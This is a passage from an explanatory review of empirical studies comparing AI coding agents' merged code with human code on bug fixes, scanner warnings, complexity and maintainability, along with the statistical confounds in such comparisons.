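Xia and Miller also found signs of more problems in agents' code that do not depend on commit messages. They ran two automatic scanners on the files before and after each commit. Semgrep, which looks for insecure patterns in code, produced 1.14 times as many new warnings per changed line for agents as for people, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious kind. OSV-Scanner, which checks whether a project relies on outside packages with known vulnerabilities, produced new warnings 1.10 times as often for agents, and serious ones 1.15 times as often. Scanners raise false alarms, and a warning does not prove that anyone could attack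 the program. But these differences were present when the code was merged, before anyone had decided what to repair.

Xia and Miller also examined whether a project does more corrective work after its share of agent-written code rises. When that share was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one month, the odds that a commit in the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. In a project where 20% of commits are corrective, that would raise the figure to about 21.3%. The odds rose by a similar amount, 8.6%, when they counted only commits by people.

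This is weaker evidence than the line-by-line comparison. It counts every corrective commit in the project, including repairs to old human code. The model gives each project its own baseline and adjusts for the number of commits, but Xia and Miller do not mention adjusting for the calendar month. If agents spread during a year in which projects were also fixing more bugs for other reasons, corrective commits would rise along with agent use even if agents did not cause the increase.

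### Fixes in the first month

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, asked how often a merged pull request needs another one to repair it. They used AIDev projects with at least 500 stars, which gave them 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones. First they searched for candidate fixes. A candidate had to:

- merge into the same project within 30 days of the original;
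- carry AIDev's label for a bug fix;
- edit at least one of the same files;
- share more than routine files, such as change logs, with the original.

This search also finds unrelated pull requests. For example, if the agent adds a due date to invoices and Ben later fixes a misplaced logo in the same file, Ben's pull request is a candidate. So two of the researchers read 50 pairs of pull requests and judged whether the second fixed the change that the first had introduced. They agreed on 45 of the 50 (kappa 0.77). Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the other 4,716 pairs. One of the researchers checked 100 new pairs and confirmed 54 of the 60 that the model had labeled direct fixes. Precision was the same for agents and people.

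Verification removed most of the candidates. Among the agent pull requests that the researchers could follow for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. For the comparison with people, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ended both groups on 28 June 2025, when the human data stops:

| | Merged pull requests | With a verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 2,012 | 74 (3.68%) |
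| Humans | 4,063 | 95 (2.34%) |

Within the same projects, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written code (1.10 to 2.39). About half the fixes came in the first week.

The result applies more to Codex and Devin than to agents in general. The June cut-off left only four pull requests from Cursor and no verified fixes for Copilot's pull requests, and few of Claude Code's were old enough to count. Copilot's near-absence matters because its code lasted longest in the survival studies.

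The search for fixes may also favour people by missing more of the fixes to their code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched only the agent and human pull requests in their data. Among projects with any human pull requests, AIDev averages only about eight per project over six months, probably a fraction of what people submitted. For example, 4 in every 100 merges might need a fix, whoever wrote them, with agents making three of the four fixes to agent merges and people making the rest, including all the fixes to human merges. If the data contained every agent pull request but only half the human ones, it would show 3.5 fixes per 100 agent merges and 2 per 100 human merges, a gap about as large as the one in the study. The researchers used identical search rules for both groups, but that does not remove this bias.

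The method misses some fixes to both groups' work, such as those that take longer than 30 days. It would also miss Ana's repair of the invoice dates, because she committed it directly instead of opening a pull request.

The study suggests that a high number of commits before the merge is a warning sign that an agent's pull request may need fixing afterward. Within a project, an agent pull request with ten times as many commits as another of similar size had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix.

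### Do better labels change the answer?

Rahman and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the classifier. They used the pull requests from their 88 survival analyses and collected 5,303 later commits that were the first to change at least one line. One team member labelled 618 of these commits by hand, and a second person labelled 100 of those 618. The two agreed with a kappa of 0.68, so they sometimes saw different purposes in the same change.

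Keyword rules agreed with the 618 human labels at 0.38. Three language models, used individually or combined by vote, reached 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the second human labeller. The models did just as well when they saw only the commit message, so their advantage did not come from reading the code. The keyword rules labelled too many commits as fixes, including 584 that all three models placed in the same other category, against 57 errors in the opposite direction. The rules also labelled a lingo.dev commit that restyled 128 of Devin's lines as corrective because its message began with `fix:`, while two of the three models called it perfective.

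*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) proposed agreement between models as a sign that a task is suitable for them. Rahman and colleagues found this useful for single commits too. When all three models agreed, their label matched the human one 86% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority label matched in only 54% of cases, so a person should read those commits.

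Even a good classifier gets the totals wrong if it misses more fixes than it invents, or the reverse. Researchers can correct for this once they know its error rates. Suppose a model recognises 80% of real bug fixes and mistakes 5% of other changes for fixes. If it labels 23% of all commits as fixes, the true share s must satisfy:

```
0.80 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s) = 0.23
s = 0.24
```

Rahman and colleagues did the same calculation with four categories. The table gives the share of modifying commits that were bug fixes, according to each method.

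| Method | Supervised assistants' code | Devin's code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 36.2% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Majority vote of three models | 23.1% | 23.3% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote, corrected for errors | 24.0% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Human labels on 618 commits | 28.1% | 19.3% | 21.1% |

The corrected shares are nearly equal, and their confidence intervals overlap. The human labels suggest that supervised assistants' code received more fixes, but the labelled sample was probably unusual by chance, because the models' results show a similar gap on those commits and none on the thousands of others.

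The keyword rules in their first study had classified 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code as fixes, against 32.5% for human code. Much of this gap may come from how people write commit messages. The rules could not classify 15.9% of the commits that modified human code, but only 10.6% of those that modified agents' code. Leaving out the unclassified commits shrinks the gap from 3.1 percentage points to about 1.2.

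### Where the studies conflict

By contrast, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, found fewer fixes to agents' files than to human ones. They sampled 508 files that agents had created in 100 AIDev projects and 508 that people had created in the same projects and period, and followed them until the end of January 2026. Fixes made up 11.7% of later commits to the agents' files and 16.8% of those to the human files, while new features made up 21.8% and 15.1%. Agents' files also received slightly fewer commits in total, so they averaged about 0.36 fixes each, compared with 0.56 for human files.

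These four studies appear to contradict each other more than they do, because they count different things:

| Study | What it counts | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Lines first changed by a bug fix, within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests with a verified fix, within 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Sawada and colleagues | Fixes among all later commits to a file | 11.7% | 16.8% |
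| Rahman and colleagues | Fixes among commits that first changed a line, corrected for errors | 24.0% (supervised), 24.4% (Devin) | 23.6% |

The first two rows show how often code needed a fix, which is what matters to a user who runs into the bugs. The last two show what share of changes were fixes, which also depends on how many other changes people made. Suppose that in 1,000 lines of agent code, bug fixes change 40 lines and other work changes 160, while in 1,000 lines of human code, bug fixes change 27 and other work changes 81. Fixes are then more common in the agent's code (4.0% of lines against 2.7%) but make up a smaller share of its changes (20% against 25%).

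Some of the disagreement is real. Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of corrective changes on their own data. Agents' lines received fixes at 0.68 times the human rate with labels that relied on keywords first, and at 1.37 times with labels from language models. Which group looked worse therefore depended on the classifier, though neither ratio differed significantly from 1. The language-model labels were better, and their result was closer to Xia and Miller's 1.49, which the study was too small to rule out. These results are more a reason to doubt the precision of the 1.49 than to reject it.

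Xia and Miller's labels may be much better than those keyword rules, given their kappa of 0.94. But two people reached only 0.68 in the other study, so the person who checked Xia and Miller's labels may have relied on the same cues as the classifier, such as a `fix:` prefix.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' findings also conflict with *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, which used SZZ to trace bugs and linked slightly fewer to agents' pull requests than to humans'. Both studies count pull requests that later needed a repair. The second study found fixes by keyword and traced them with SZZ, which is error-prone, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked that each fix matched its cause. Their evidence is stronger on that point, but their data may include too few human fixes.

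Sawada and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with a higher rate of fixes, since agents' files had fewer fixes per file as well as a smaller share. But they excluded Codex, which had the highest rate of verified fixes in the other study. They also counted fixes to any line in a file, including lines that people added later. Their automatic classifier has a precision of about 78%. They acknowledge that developers may avoid files they find hard to understand.

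Agents' code from 2025 and early 2026 probably needed somewhat more bug fixes than human code in the same projects. The two studies that measured this most directly both found a difference in that direction, and the scanner warnings also suggest it. But both confidence intervals come close to 1, and the difference is small, at about one extra fixed line or pull request in every 75.

### Who fixes agents' code?

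The studies' findings also seem to differ on who does the repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents opened 69.6% of the 263 verified fixes to their own merges, while people opened 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. The agent's own share was 95% for Copilot and 59% for Codex. But Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the commits that first modified agents' lines, and Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83.2% of all later commits to agents' files.

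Much of the gap comes from counting fixes in one case and all changes in the other. Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, provide an example. They studied 2,010 later references to agents' pull requests in AIDev. Agents made only 88 of these, 84 of them to the same agent's earlier work, and 68% of the 88 were to fix, undo or retire something. In a sample of references by people, the share was 41%. Agents mostly came back to correct their own work, but people came back so much more often that they probably made most of the corrections too. (Many of them had an agent's help.)

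Different denominators do not explain all the differences between the two studies. In Rahman and colleagues' data, language models labeled about 15% of agents' changes to Devin's code as bug fixes, compared with about 25% of people's changes. People made six times as many changes, so agents made only about a tenth of the bug-fixing commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, by contrast, found that Devin had opened 73% of the verified fixes to its own merges.

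Timing explains some of this. Devin changed its own code a median of 2.8 days after the merge, so a 30-day limit catches most of its repairs but misses many that people make later. When Rahman and colleagues counted follow-up pull requests of all kinds within 30 days, the share made by agents rose to 25.5% for Devin's code. Of 20 sampled changes that Devin made to its own code, 14 continued the original task or a series of similar ones. Copilot typically changed its own code after six weeks, and 14 of its 20 sampled changes were unrelated later maintenance.

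Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also probably missed many fixes by people, because they had few human pull requests to search and none opened after June, although their data on agents ran through July. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, would count a repair by Codex as human, because they identified who made each change mainly by account name and Codex commits under the developer's name. When they also counted co-author lines that named an agent, the human share fell from 87.7% to 83.7%. The true share of fixes made by agents is therefore likely to be below 70%, and their share of all changes somewhat above 12%.

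Xia and Miller's result falls in between. Counted by line, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent-written code in their data, and people made the rest. All the projects they studied had used agents for months, and they followed the projects until May 2026, when agents were doing more of the work.

It is safest for someone like Ana to assume that people will do most of the later work on an agent's code, even if the agent makes many of the early repairs. An agent's repair can also take up human time that the project's history doesn't record. If Ana had asked the agent to correct the invoice dates, the history would have recorded the fix as the agent's, even though a user noticed the fault and Ana worked out that the server was in another time zone.

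## What happens to a project's code quality over months of agent use?

Reverts, survival and bug fixes measure one piece of code at a time, but a project can also get worse through a series of changes that each look acceptable. Suppose Ana asks an agent for a charity discount, then an early-payment discount, then one for large orders. Each time, the agent adds another condition to the function that calculates the total. Every change is short and works, so nobody reverts or fixes it. After a year the function has nine nested conditions, and Ben needs a day for a change that used to take an hour. Researchers have to measure whole projects before and after the projects adopt an agent to find effects like this.

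### Before and after Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?*, tracked code quality in 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. (An earlier version of the paper had 807 projects, and the published version is called *Speed at the Cost of Quality*. This is not the study by He, Agarwal and colleagues on code review at a software firm.) They dated each adoption from the first Cursor configuration file in the project's history and collected monthly data up to August 2025. They used SonarQube, which analyzes code without running it, to count warnings about possible faults, measure the share of duplicated lines, and score the code's complexity, which rises with branches and nesting.

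A plain before-and-after comparison would mislead, because most projects grow, and larger projects have more warnings. The study therefore used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in similar projects that did not adopt the tool. In this invented example, the invoice program adopts Cursor and another project does not:

| | Warnings before | Warnings six months later | Change |
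|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice program | 200 | 280 | +40% |
| Similar project without Cursor | 150 | 180 | +20% |

If the invoice program's warnings had also grown by 20%, it would now have 240. It has 280, so Cursor's estimated effect is an increase of about 17%.

The estimate is right only if the two projects would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups had similar trends before adoption. He and colleagues matched each adopter with three projects that had the same main programming language, a similar age and a similar pattern of activity over the previous six months. This gave them 1,380 comparison projects, some of which were matched to several adopters. They found no significant difference in trend before adoption on any of their five measures. This check can't rule out the effects of another change that starts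 when a project adopts Cursor. If Ana adopted Cursor because she was about to begin a large rewrite, the estimate of Cursor's effect would include the effects of the rewrite.

Because projects adopted Cursor at different times, the researchers fitted a model to all the months when projects weren't using it, including the adopters' earlier months. They used this model to predict how each adopter would have developed without Cursor, and compared the predictions with what happened.

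| Measure | Average change after adoption | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | 4.4 |
| Lines added | +28.6% | 13.7 |
| Warnings | +30.3% | 6.7 |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | 4.8 |
| Complexity | +41.6% | 7.6 |

The increases in commits and duplication could easily be chance. The average for lines added conceals a short burst of activity. At its peak, adopters added nearly four times as many lines as expected, but the gain was significant only in the first two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high afterward. (The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25%, which does not match its table of results.)

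Much of the increase came from the projects having more code. In a second model that accounted for changes in project size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% figure better reflects how the code itself changed, while the 42% figure better reflects how much more complexity the maintainers had to deal with.

The second model also linked complexity and warnings to slower work later. Its coefficients imply that doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines added in the next month by about 39%, and doubling its warnings reduces them by about a third. (The paper gives reductions of 64.5% and 50.3%, but those are the increases the same coefficients imply when complexity or warnings halve.) Lines added are a crude measure of speed, since a developer who simplifies a function may add very few.

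These effects are too small to explain why the burst of activity ended. He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have had to about triple to cancel the burst. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. In months when developers were still editing the configuration files, projects did add more code than expected.

A configuration file shows that someone tried Cursor, but not how much they used it. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited those files also made at least 80% of the commits, which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the rise. The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers already used. The projects were mostly small, with a median of three contributors, and the tools date from before autumn 2025. The study did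 not count bugs, but its results are consistent with the link Xia and Miller found between a project's share of agent-written code and later fixes.

### Warnings that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced warnings to individual commits. They collected 302,579 commits with marks of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. They ran checking tools on the changed files before and after each commit, and counted a warning as introduced by the commit if it was new and on a changed line. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced warnings, but those commits averaged 17.5 each.

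| Type of warning | Example | Number introduced | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell (a sign of code that is hard to maintain) | A variable that nothing uses | 432,748 | 25,740 |
| Correctness | A name that the program never defines | 28,931 | 1,650 |
| Security | A file path built from unchecked input | 22,687 | 5,142 |

At the last check, 22.7% of the trackable warnings were still present. The share was almost the same for warnings more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). Steady cleanup would have left a smaller share of the older warnings. The similar shares suggest that most removals happen early and that the remaining warnings tend to stay, although the older commits may have introduced different kinds of warning.

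The overall share of warnings still present, 22.7%, may be too low for a typical commit. Liu and colleagues checked 99 warnings by hand and judged 85 to be real problems. Their reported accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 were still present, about twice the overall share. They drew this sample from commits they had already checked, so it probably gave less weight to the few commits with huge numbers of warnings.

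A warning can also disappear without anyone fixing it, because the study counts it as gone if someone deletes or completely rewrites the file. The search for commits covered every branch, so warnings in work that a project never merged could count as gone too.

Some types of warning are more likely than others to mean that code will fail. In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, `cache`. That code would crash every time it ran, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In Stirling-PDF, a Claude commit left a harmless unused variable, which the maintainer removed the next day. Many security warnings fall between these extremes. For example, a file path built from unchecked input is dangerous only if an attacker can control the input.

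Code smells make up 89.3% of the warnings, so the total mostly reflects how tidy the code is and how much effort it may take to change. Correctness warnings are a much more direct sign of failures, but only about one commit in 180 introduced any. A report with no warnings doesn't show that the code is correct. The agent's invoice date bug probably wouldn't have triggered a warning, because getting today's date from a server is valid code.

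The AI tools' commits also removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than they added. But they added more correctness warnings than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed. Liu and colleagues could not reliably identify code written without AI, so they did not compare these numbers with human commits. Their study therefore can't show whether people leave fewer problems behind.

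### Is agents' code harder to build on?

Warnings and complexity scores are indirect measures of maintainability, meaning how easily someone can change the code later. A more direct test is to have someone change it. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, did this with agents as the later developers. (The benchmark of later-discovered bugs by Patel, Liao and colleagues is separate work.)

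The researchers started with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, three of them versions of SWE-bench. For each task, they deleted the contents of the functions involved and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed the tests for the old behavior and did not already solve the benchmark's issue. An agent then tried to solve that issue twice, once starting from the original human code and once from the rewritten code. Since the issue and its tests were the same both times, any difference in success should come from the starting code.

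Four models on four benchmarks gave 16 comparisons. In 12 of them, agents solved fewer tasks when building on agent code. They solved more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, from 45.2% to 32.0%. On average, the solve rate fell most for refactoring tasks (8.2 percentage points) and least for bug fixes (4.1 points).

Some of the individual comparisons are very noisy, because each model had one attempt per task and the smallest benchmark contributed only 16 tasks. The combined result is more convincing. In 454 cases, an agent succeeded on one version of the code and failed on the other, and in 64.3% of those cases it succeeded on the human version. If it made no difference who wrote the code, that share should be close to half.

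Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted which version would succeed. The odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92) when the agent had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors. The complexity of the first change did not predict which version would succeed.

For example, suppose a function in the invoice program stops with an error if a customer has no payment terms. An agent rewrites it to assume 30 days without reporting an error. Both versions pass the existing tests because none of them covers such a customer. Later, Ana asks for a list of customers with missing terms. An agent that relies on the error to find them will produce an empty list, and no complexity score would have revealed the problem beforehand.

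This explains only part of the gap, since a language model that examined the failures linked about a fifth of them to such a difference. The tests may also favor the human code, because they come from fixes that people had built on that code. A test that expects a particular kind of error, for example, may fail on the agent's version even if a user would find both versions acceptable. The models may also have seen the human code in training. The result is fairly good evidence that agents' code can cause trouble later, but the gap may not be the same size in ordinary projects.

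It also doesn't show whether people would have the same difficulty. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without AI assistance. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

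The median time was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Automatic code quality scores did not differ significantly either.

The experiment was too small to rule out a medium-sized effect. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 developers in the second phase. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates.

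The experiment took place in late 2024, and most of the AI-assisted participants used completion or chat tools, so it provides little evidence about code that an agent writes almost alone. It also tested only one extension of one feature. The invoice program's nested discounts would not cause much trouble if there were only one or two of them instead of nine.

### Can a benchmark simulate months of maintenance?

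*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which an agent's earlier decisions affect its later work. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python repositories. In each task, the agent starts from an old version of a project and works toward a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead.

One agent, the architect, reads the tests that the later version passes and the current code fails, then writes up to five requirements. A second agent, the programmer, edits the code to meet them, and a separate system runs the tests. The cycle repeats up to 20 times. The same model usually fills both roles.

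After each round, the benchmark measures how much of the distance the agents have covered:

```
progress = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start)
           / (tests passing in the later version − tests passing at the start)
```

Suppose 100 tests pass at the start and 150 pass in the later version, a gap of 50. If 125 pass after the first round, 120 after the second and 150 after the third, progress is 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0. If fewer tests pass than at the start, the loss is divided by the starting number, so −1 means the agents broke everything that had worked. EvoScore is the weighted average of these values, where round *i* has weight γ to the power *i*. With γ = 1, all rounds count equally and the score is 0.63. With γ = 2, the weights are 2, 4 and 8, and the score rises to 0.76 because the last round, which went best, counts most.

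Chen and colleagues tested 20 models. Most got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a previously passing test, and only two, both Claude Opus models, got through more than half. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, with the largest gains among those released in 2026. The paper came out in March 2026, so its figures probably understate what agents can do now.

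SWE-CI is closer to real maintenance than SWE-bench, but an agent can get a low EvoScore either because it wrote code that is hard to extend or because it can't do the later tasks even when the code is good. Patel and colleagues' design separates these causes by giving an agent the same task on different code. A benchmark could combine the approaches by having several agents separately maintain a project for 20 rounds, then giving each result to the same new agent.

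The simulation's final requirements are also fixed in advance, because they come from tests that people wrote for a version that already exists. The programmer is allowed to read those tests. Ana's users don't supply tests with their requests, and some of them change their minds. Such benchmarks can measure how well an agent handles its own earlier code, which SWE-bench can't, but like SWE-bench they miss any fault that no test covers, such as the wrong invoice dates.

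### More code, but few more releases

A repository's activity greatly exaggerates the extra work that agents deliver, which makes it hard to weigh that work against any decline in quality. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting completion tools, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. For interactive agents alone, lines of code rose by 741% and releases by 20%.

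Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Across four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since one can contain anything from a single correction to a year's work. The study could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

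When commits grow faster than releases, the same rate of faults per commit means more faults in each release. If commits rise by 180% and releases by 30%, each release contains about 2.2 times as many commits as before. An agent could then match the human rate of faults per commit while users found more than twice as many faults in each new version.

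## Is the agent responsible for the difference, or the task, the project and the reviewer?

Most comparisons between agent-written and human code use data from ordinary projects, where no researcher decided who would write what. If an agent's code needs more fixes than a human's, the agent may have written worse code, but it may also have had harder tasks, a busier project or a less careful reviewer. Statisticians call these other explanations confounds. Some make agents look better and others make them look worse, so a study that ignores them can be wrong in either direction.

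### People choose what to delegate

Suppose Ana asks the agent to correct a misspelled label and add a missing date check, and asks Ben to redesign the tax rules. Ben's code will probably need more repairs than the agent's, even if Ben is the better programmer.

Microsoft warns in its account of Copilot's work for the .NET team that the agent's pull requests are "not randomly sampled", because people keep the complex work that needs judgment and give the agent more limited tasks. One engineer assigned Copilot more than 20 issues after skimming each one to check that the problem was clear and the scope manageable. One issue, about using Windows' own cryptography library, still turned out to need difficult design decisions. Its pull request ran to more than 20 commits, and the team eventually closed it.

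Copilot's merge rate in `dotnet/runtime` rose from 41.7% in May 2025 to about 71% in early 2026. Microsoft attributes the rise to people learning what to assign, how to write instructions and how to work with the agent. The models behind Copilot may have improved too, but the merge rate alone isn't enough to separate the two causes.

Delegation also affects what kind of code an agent writes. Tests made up 65.7% of the lines added by Copilot's merged pull requests, compared with 49.9% in a sample of 500 human pull requests. Test code tends to change less than other code, so Copilot's lines would last longer on average even if they were no better. The age of the tasks could also make its code last longer. A fifth of the issues linked to Copilot's pull requests were more than two years old and had stayed open because no one had prioritized them. If few people use the affected features, few will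 notice a mistake in the fix.

To separate the agent's effect from the task's, Rahman and colleagues compared similar tasks in their first survival study, using the task labels in AIDev. Bug fixes made up 41.3% of the supervised assistants' pull requests and 35.0% of the human ones. When the researchers compared code only within the same repository and type of task, the assistants' hazard ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.77, and the ratio for all agents together rose from 0.83 to 0.87. The type of task therefore explains little of the difference in survival.

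Task difficulty could still explain some of the difference. The labels come from titles and descriptions, so a corrected typo and a week-long search for a timing fault both count as fixes. A project could have someone estimate each task's difficulty before work starts, because a task looks harder once an agent has failed at it.

### A difference that reverses within projects

Rahman and colleagues repeated earlier studies on their own data and found that 51.7% of Devin's merged pull requests had a line modified within 30 days, compared with 46.0% of human ones. But in the 31 repositories that contained both, Devin's were less likely to be modified than human ones. The table shows this reversal as odds (modified requests divided by unmodified ones).

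| Comparison | Devin's odds of modification, relative to human odds |
|---|---|
| All repositories | 1.26 |
| The 31 shared repositories, pooled | 0.86 |
| The same 31, comparing only within each repository | 0.77 |

All of Devin's requests came from those 31 repositories, so only the human comparison group changed between the first two rows. The ratio of 0.86 implies that about 55% of the human requests in those repositories had a line modified within 30 days. The overall human figure was lower because it included slower-moving projects where Devin had no merged work. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox.

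The reversal is good evidence that the raw gap came from the mix of projects, but much weaker evidence that Devin's code is better than human code. Even for all agents together, the ratio within repositories was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

Mixing projects made Devin look worse, but it would make an agent that worked mostly in quiet projects look better. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026), a study of what reviewers write about agent and human pull requests, cites evidence that agents leave traces more often in larger projects than in the smallest ones. Farrag gives this as a reason to compare agent and human pull requests within the same repository.

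Even that may not be enough, because people and agents can work in different parts of one project. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the changes that changed or deleted agent-written lines, although people made far more commits overall. They infer that agents tend to work on existing agent code and in a different part of the codebase from people. In the invoice program, the agent might maintain the export code while Ben works on the tax calculation, which changes with every new tax law. A closer comparison would match files by purpose, age and recent activity. But each extra condition leaves fewer pairs to compare, and Devin's 31 repositories were already too few for a precise answer.

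### Merged code has passed a reviewer

Studies of merged code cannot observe the changes that reviewers turned away. Suppose Ana reads the agent's changes very carefully and gives Ben's only a quick look:

| | Agent | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty changes among them | 40 | 20 |
| Faulty changes that Ana rejects | 30 | 5 |
| Changes merged | 70 | 95 |
| Faulty changes among those merged | 10 (14%) | 15 (16%) |

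The agent proposed twice as many faulty changes as Ben, but its merged code has a slightly lower fault rate. If Ana stopped checking the agent's work so closely, its record would get worse even though the agent had not changed. The merged history therefore measures the agent and its reviewer together.

The direction of this bias depends on which group gets the stricter review, and the evidence is mixed. Projects reject a larger share of agents' pull requests than of humans', which suggests that agents get stricter review. But Duma and colleagues, as cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. Developers will have checked some of these without leaving a record, or relied on an automatic reviewer such as the one that comments on every pull request in `dotnet/runtime`.

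Xia and Miller estimated how quickly agent-written lines changed relative to human-written ones in each of 177 projects. They then tested whether six characteristics of the projects could explain why this ratio was higher in some than in others. Only the share of merged pull requests that nobody had reviewed had a statistically significant link to the ratio. If that share is 10 percentage points higher in one of two otherwise similar projects, the model predicts that its ratio will be about 6% higher, for example 1.16 instead of 1.10.

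This is an association, and there are several reasons for caution:

- Projects that skip review may also give agents vaguer instructions or use them for more experimental features.
- The ratio counts modifications of every kind, not just bug fixes.
- The review figure covers all of a project's pull requests, so it doesn't show whether the agent's own code went unreviewed.
- The confidence interval runs from almost no increase to about 12% per 10 points, and the six characteristics together explain only 6% of the variation between projects.
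- Xia and Miller chose the six after exploring the data, which makes a chance finding more likely.

The paper also suggests that the ratio is higher in projects with weak testing. In its table, however, agents' lines changed relatively faster in projects where tests made up more of the changed files, although that result was not significant.

The person using the agent may also matter. Rahman and colleagues suggest that code from Copilot and Codex may have lasted longer than Devin's because a developer on the project starts each task and takes responsibility for the result, whereas Devin takes tasks from a whole team. They did not measure this. The agents do differ in who submits their work. In Farrag's data, the pull request's author was an owner, member or collaborator of the project for 51% of the review comments on Cursor's pull requests and 38% of those on Codex's, compared with 7% for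 Devin and 1% for Copilot, which both open pull requests through bot accounts. A ranking of agents therefore partly reflects who steers them.

To separate the agent's effect from the reviewer's, a researcher would have to examine rejected changes too and report faults per proposed change. Nobody uses rejected code, so experts would have to look for its faults, much as METR's maintainers did. The combined measure is the right one for a team that only wants to know how its merged code will hold up, as long as the team keeps reviewing in the same way.

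### Who wrote the code?

A comparison also depends on having the right code in each group. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents, by reading the commits that changed source files. A second person labelled 100 of them independently, and the two agreed closely (kappa 0.85).

| Who made the substantive changes | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | 218 | 67.1% |
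| The agent and a person | 71 | 21.8% |
| Only a person | 20 | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 16 | 4.9% |

The human group had a similar problem. In their second study, Rahman and colleagues checked 200 of its pull requests and estimated that 5.5% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 8.9%) showed that an AI tool had written the code or the description. Another 21.0% came from automation bots, such as those that update dependencies, but these added so few lines that removing them made almost no difference.

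The 5.5% is a minimum, since AI use on a developer's own computer may leave no trace. According to Microsoft's account from spring 2026, most of the team's pull requests involved significant use of AI, a judgment based on the author's conversations with colleagues. Farrag calls the comparison group "human" for brevity, but explains that it consists of pull requests without detected signs of an agent.

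Mixing the groups usually makes a real difference look smaller. Suppose that agents introduce a fault in 6 of every 100 changes and people in 4, a true difference of two faults per 100. If people wrote 10% of the changes attributed to agents, the agent group will show 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 faults per 100. The human group depends on how much hidden AI-written code it contains:

| "Human" changes that agents really wrote | Faults per 100 "agent" changes | Faults per 100 "human" changes | Measured difference |
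|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 5.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

The general rule is:

```
measured difference = true difference × (1 − a − h)
```

Here *a* is the share of the agent group that people wrote, and *h* is the share of the human group that agents wrote. With the audited figures of 6.2% and 5.5%, a study would understate the true difference by about 12%. If people also wrote half of the code in the mixed requests, the understatement would be about 23%.

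The problem grows as AI use spreads, because AI writes more of the code that has no agent's mark. The true difference is two faults per 100 in every row of the table, but a study would need about nine times as many changes to detect it in the last row as in the first. A later study might report that the gap between agents and people had nearly closed when only the labels had become less accurate.

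The rule assumes that hidden AI-written code is as faulty as code that carries an agent's mark. If Ben uses an agent only for routine work and checks every line, his hidden AI-written code may be better than what he writes by hand. The human group would then look more reliable than it is, and the gap could widen.

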